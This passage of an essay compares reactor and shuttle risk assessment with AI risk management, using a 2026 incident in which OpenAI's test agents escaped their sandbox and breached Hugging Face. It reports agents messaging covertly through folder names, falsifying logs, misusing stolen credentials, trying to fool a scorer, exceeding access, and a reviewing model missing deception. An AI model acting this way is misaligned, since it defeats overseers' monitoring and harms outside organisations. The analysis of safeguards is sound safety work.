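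The code does not require a numerical estimate. A developer may use a rating such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against severity, or a range of probabilities. Each developer must also define its own risk tiers, based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Two developers could therefore both follow the code and produce estimates that cannot be compared.

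Jackson and colleagues found that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and the commitments that 16 developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul also leave the details of the method largely open. Neither sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and no law elsewhere appears to. The figures in the California law define how large a disaster must be to count, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

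So far, developers have been able to fit these legal duties into their existing methods. OpenAI wrote one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets both the European and Californian requirements. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, remained the foundation of its approach.

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety rules in the United States (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules could make thresholds binding without requiring developers to state how likely a catastrophe is.

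## Which lessons from reactors and the shuttle carry over to AI?

AI developers can borrow five practices from the reactor and shuttle cases even though nobody has a trustworthy probability of an AI catastrophe. An incident in July 2026 helps test how well each one fits. AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Agents are programs that use software tools to carry out a task without step-by-step instructions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test ran in a "sandbox", an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of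 them had joined the attack.

### Find the weak points before certifying a total

Finding the weak valves at Surry and the shuttle's riskiest tiles was useful even though the estimates of total risk were uncertain. A developer could draw the same kind of tree for an AI accident, such as an agent escaping its sandbox.

OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they fetched software packages from an internal server and found flaws in it that they used to get out. Many separate sandboxes depended on that server, just as both pumps in the imaginary plant depended on one power supply. An analyst who drew the tree around one sandbox would have left the server out. Including it would have shown, even without a failure rate, that a single failure could defeat the isolation of every sandbox.

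Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) suits the barriers around an AI model better than the model itself. Jackson and colleagues point out that PRA assumes analysts can identify most types of failure in advance, while an AI system can fail in ways that hide its errors. For example, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in the names of folders on the server, a hazard that analysts would have been unlikely to list.

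*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how the nuclear industry combines PRA with deterministic analysis, in which engineers study a limited set of accidents without assigning them probabilities. An AI developer could do the same by assuming that an AI agent has taken over the package server and checking whether this would harm anything outside the sandbox.

OpenAI later moved in this direction. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing, and teams of AI agents that the company assigned to break out of them. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses they found. A regulator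 could ask every developer for a ranked list of such weaknesses and repairs, which would be useful even if no developer could state a total risk.

### Do not multiply safeguards that share a cause

Suppose a developer has three safeguards against dangerous actions by an AI agent: a filter on the agent's instructions, a monitor that reads its actions, and a reviewer that must approve risky steps. Each misses one dangerous action in 100. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same action one time in 1,000,000.

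Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats all three at once. The chance that a dangerous action gets through is then:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

That is one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the first estimate, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, but halving the probability of the shared cause would roughly halve it.

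A likely shared cause of failure is using the same AI model both to act and to check. If training left the model with a blind spot, it would affect both jobs. METR faced this problem in its own investigation. It had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model.

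METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. METR saw no specific sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but could not rule it out. METR also said that people could not have read so much material in the time available.

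The agents' records were another possible shared cause of failure. If an agent can falsify a log, all the monitors that rely on it will fail together, however many there are. METR found that agents had worked out how to make the log show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the records contained such substitutions, all of them small tests that were easy to spot.

A developer can measure how often its safeguards fail together. Suppose it tests two monitors on 10,000 planted dangerous actions, and each misses about 100. If the monitors fail independently, about one action should get past both. If a tenth of their misses share a cause, about 11 should. The result depends on the planted actions, which may be cruder than what a capable model would try.

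Combining different kinds of safeguards, such as a network block and an AI monitor, also helps. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot by a route that bypassed the network restrictions. The company then added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough, according to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

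Shared causes are harder to find in AI than in a reactor, where an engineer can follow a power line from one pump to the next. Two AI models may share a weakness because their developers trained them on much the same text, a link that no drawing would show. Agents can also spread a failure to one another, which broken pumps don't do. When one of OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials, it posted them where the others could use them.

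### Treat anomalies as precursors

Like NASA with its eroding O-rings, OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and its technical report gives their dates.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent, with a task it could not complete, tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed | – |
| By 26 May | Agents were leaving messages on the server and had reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
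| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the server | Staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made the server fail | Staff took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents found another way out, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |

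Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The decision on 27 June most resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings, because staff knew the agents were using the server in an unintended way and let the test continue. A week later, staff shut the server down and repaired it, which was a stronger response than anything NASA did about erosion before Challenger. But they treated the problem as a software flaw. The leaders in charge of incidents did not know how much the agents' messages to one another mattered, so the tests restarted while the agents still tended to look for ways around the barriers.

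NASA's managers took each successful flight as proof that the shuttle was safe. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone treated the earlier escapes as proof that the sandbox was safe, but reviewers made a similar mistake in September, when they judged the sandbox by whether harm had followed. Mediafax reports that, when some alerts came in, they took an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not reached the outside world, although it had already sent requests there.

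After the attack, OpenAI treated the incidents as warnings and made some sacrifices in response. It stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the activity, which it had never planned to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it also moved resources to safety when it paused frontier training in August. On 20 September, an agent reached the chatbot. A monitor caught it after about 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, described the upgrades made since July as insufficient. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and decided never to resume training the model involved.

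OpenAI said it would restart training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By contrast, Lawrence Mulloy's 1985 constraint on shuttle launches was waived six times in a row and delayed no launches.

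Critics think OpenAI still moves too fast. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) lists the decisions OpenAI's employees made before the attack, including how quickly to resume testing the same models after partial repairs. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

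OpenAI has also searched its past records for similar events, as analysts at Oak Ridge did with reports from nuclear plants. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In one case, on 18 June, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government health portal and opened some private files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. Several other AI companies have also disclosed precursor incidents.

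Reactor analysts could grade a precursor with an event tree. Nobody has a tree that leads from the Hugging Face attack to a catastrophe, so nobody can say whether the attack had a one in 100 or a one in a million chance of becoming one. A regulator could instead grade incidents by how many barriers were left when each incident stopped, and collect the reports from all developers in one place.

The test conditions also complicate the comparison. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' products have, to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, restoring the standard instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems by as much as a factor of 100. That is reassuring about any single session, but if customers run 100 times as many sessions as the researchers do, a hundredfold reduction would leave the same number of incidents.

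Under OpenAI's new procedures, teams that receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it fell on those who wanted to delay. The procedure depends on someone answering the alert, and OpenAI says it is working on tools to stop a test if nobody does.

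### Separate the estimator from whoever wants to launch

NASA's managers wanted the shuttle to fly and estimated its risk themselves, whereas the Lewis Committee checked WASH-1400. AI developers have begun to let in outside evaluators and have given them more access over time, but the developers still set the terms of the evaluators' work.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Two months later, three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded how well its safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. METR said that OpenAI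 had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

METR also acknowledged that, while editing, its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their choices about wording and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations for future work is not fully independent, even if it takes no money from them.

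Despite these limits, the investigation reached a different explanation from the company's. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. These explanations call for different remedies, because hiding the answers would not stop an agent that was studying the scorer.

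*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. The July attack supports this argument, because the model behind most of it was never going to be released and so would not have undergone a pre-release test.

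In October, Anthropic began to give a METR team "employee-like access", and METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise in how tests of AI can go wrong and should hold no shares in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

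The terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, are an example of a compromise. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

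That last rule matters because OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, before the agreements, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputed this. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks who will pay the evaluators.

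The Lewis Committee is an imperfect analogy for AI evaluators, who have less power behind them. The Committee reviewed a published calculation for a regulator that could shut reactors down, whereas AI evaluators review confidential work by invitation. Very few groups do this work. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods would affect its assessments of both companies.

Outside reviewers also need a way to check that a company has acted on their findings. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. In *Principles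 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that such work may achieve little if the findings don't affect decisions. It proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on each. A regulator could go further by charging developers a fee, choosing the evaluator and setting the scope of the evaluation.

### Publish the range where decision-makers will read it

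Summaries of AI evaluations can leave out caveats, as WASH-1400's Executive Summary did. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of the tasks it could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model, so a single figure without that caveat would have misled anyone who relied on it.

A useful summary would put the assumption in the same sentence as the estimate, for example (with invented numbers) "between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year, if the monitors see everything the agent does". A minister could then ask about the range and the assumption, both of which a single figure of one in 1,000 would omit. The summary should also state which harms the analysts left out, what would change the estimate and which version of the model it covers.

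AI developers have a reason for secrecy that Rasmussen's team mostly lacked. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Jackson and colleagues recommend disclosure in tiers, so the public might see the estimated range and the main assumptions while a regulator or evaluator sees the full risk model. But most outside experts then couldn't trace a calculation from beginning to end, a problem the Lewis Committee had complained about in WASH-1400.

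### How AI differs from a reactor or a rocket

The reactors at Surry and Peach Bottom ran for decades, and lessons from one year still applied the next. Developers replace their leading AI models every few months. If a model serves for six months without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on its monthly chance of disaster is still about 39%, and the count starts again with its successor. Developers have plenty of data on small failures, since a million sessions without a given fault put the upper bound on its rate at three in a million per session. But a model's behaviour can change even during training, and OpenAI found that serious cases of agents sharing information without permission rose sharply over a single training run.

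More records alone would not supply the missing component failure rates for AI, because software flaws do not cause failures at a steady rate. A valve that fails once in 1,000 uses will probably keep failing at that rate, as will the next valve of the same make. A software flaw does nothing until somebody finds it, and then exploiting it works nearly every time. The flaws in OpenAI's package server existed before May 2026 but had caused no failures, so a failure rate measured over that period would have been useless by July.

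An O-ring behaves the same way on a test stand as in flight, apart from differences in heat and pressure, but an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests without a dangerous action. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the chance of a dangerous action at one in 1,000. If the model recognised 99% of the tests, only 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and nobody would know which 30. The bound is then about one in 10. In July, agents looked for ways to falsify their own records because they expected the scorer to read them, though OpenAI had not built that check.

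Adversaries also adapt. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker chooses the plant with the weakest wall. If a system has 100 entrances and each has a 1% chance of being unlocked, someone who tries one at random gets in 1% of the time, while someone who tries them all gets in 63% of the time. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about by 6 July, and its agents had found new ones by 9 July. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its total, but an AI risk estimate that left out deliberate attacks would omit much of what people worry about.

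The last difference is the size of the worst case. A reactor core holds a known amount of radioactive material, so Rasmussen's team could calculate a largest accident, with 3,300 early deaths. There is no agreed physical limit on an AI disaster short of the death of everyone, so an estimate of expected deaths can depend on the largest accident the analyst chooses to include. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident only five times less likely. Each step up then contributes twice as many expected deaths as the one before, and most of the total comes from the largest accident included.

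### Wider ranges or no number?

Jackson and colleagues see these differences as problems for research to solve. They think PRA fits AI poorly without major adaptation, but they still want quantitative models, because it is hard to rank precautions or set limits using descriptions alone. One approach they review is the Bayesian network, a map of how each event changes the probability of others, which analysts can update as test results and incidents come in. This approach suits AI's rapid design changes and missing failure rates quite well. Both are reasons to give a wide range of probabilities with an expiry date, since new evidence can narrow it.

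Test detection and adaptive attackers are harder to handle because they bias risk estimates downward. A clean test result is therefore a weak reason to lower an estimate, though a dangerous action is still a good reason to raise one. Widening the range equally on both sides doesn't correct for this. An analyst could report a lower bound based on the model's observed behavior and give no upper bound until the tests improve.

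*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), which is about AI that controls physical machines, criticizes conventional risk assessment for relying on subjective expert judgement. It proposes that analysts instead build an accurate model of a system's surroundings, draw scenarios from it at their real-world frequencies, and calculate a figure for the remaining risk. This may work for driving, where the mix of traffic and weather can be measured. It is much less promising against hackers, who look for the scenarios the analysts left out.

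Narayanan and Kapoor argue against putting a probability on human extinction, and their argument is strongest where the worst harm has no agreed limit. A government can still act without a number. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition that treats some risks as intolerable in themselves, as when countries banned chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines without first agreeing on a probability. A similar ban on, say, AI systems that can copy themselves out of a developer's control would need a clear definition and a way to check compliance.

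Researchers also disagree about whether nuclear power is the right model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how they use the comparison and finds that those who write about domestic safety rules are quite optimistic about it. They want to borrow risk thresholds set in advance, a strong safety culture and lessons from nuclear liability law. Jackson and colleagues took inspiration from WASH-1400 but think the comparison misleads on a basic point, because engineers can specify and limit the ways a reactor fails but cannot yet do so for a general-purpose AI system. Anyone persuaded by Downer would object for a different reason, since he doubts that the nuclear industry's own risk totals deserved their authority.

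Both objections apply mainly to the totals. Developers can report incidents, stop when an alarm is unexplained and let outsiders check their work without estimating a failure rate. A regulator who copied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, but not the inspections and reporting that support it, would be copying the part of the system that fits AI worst.
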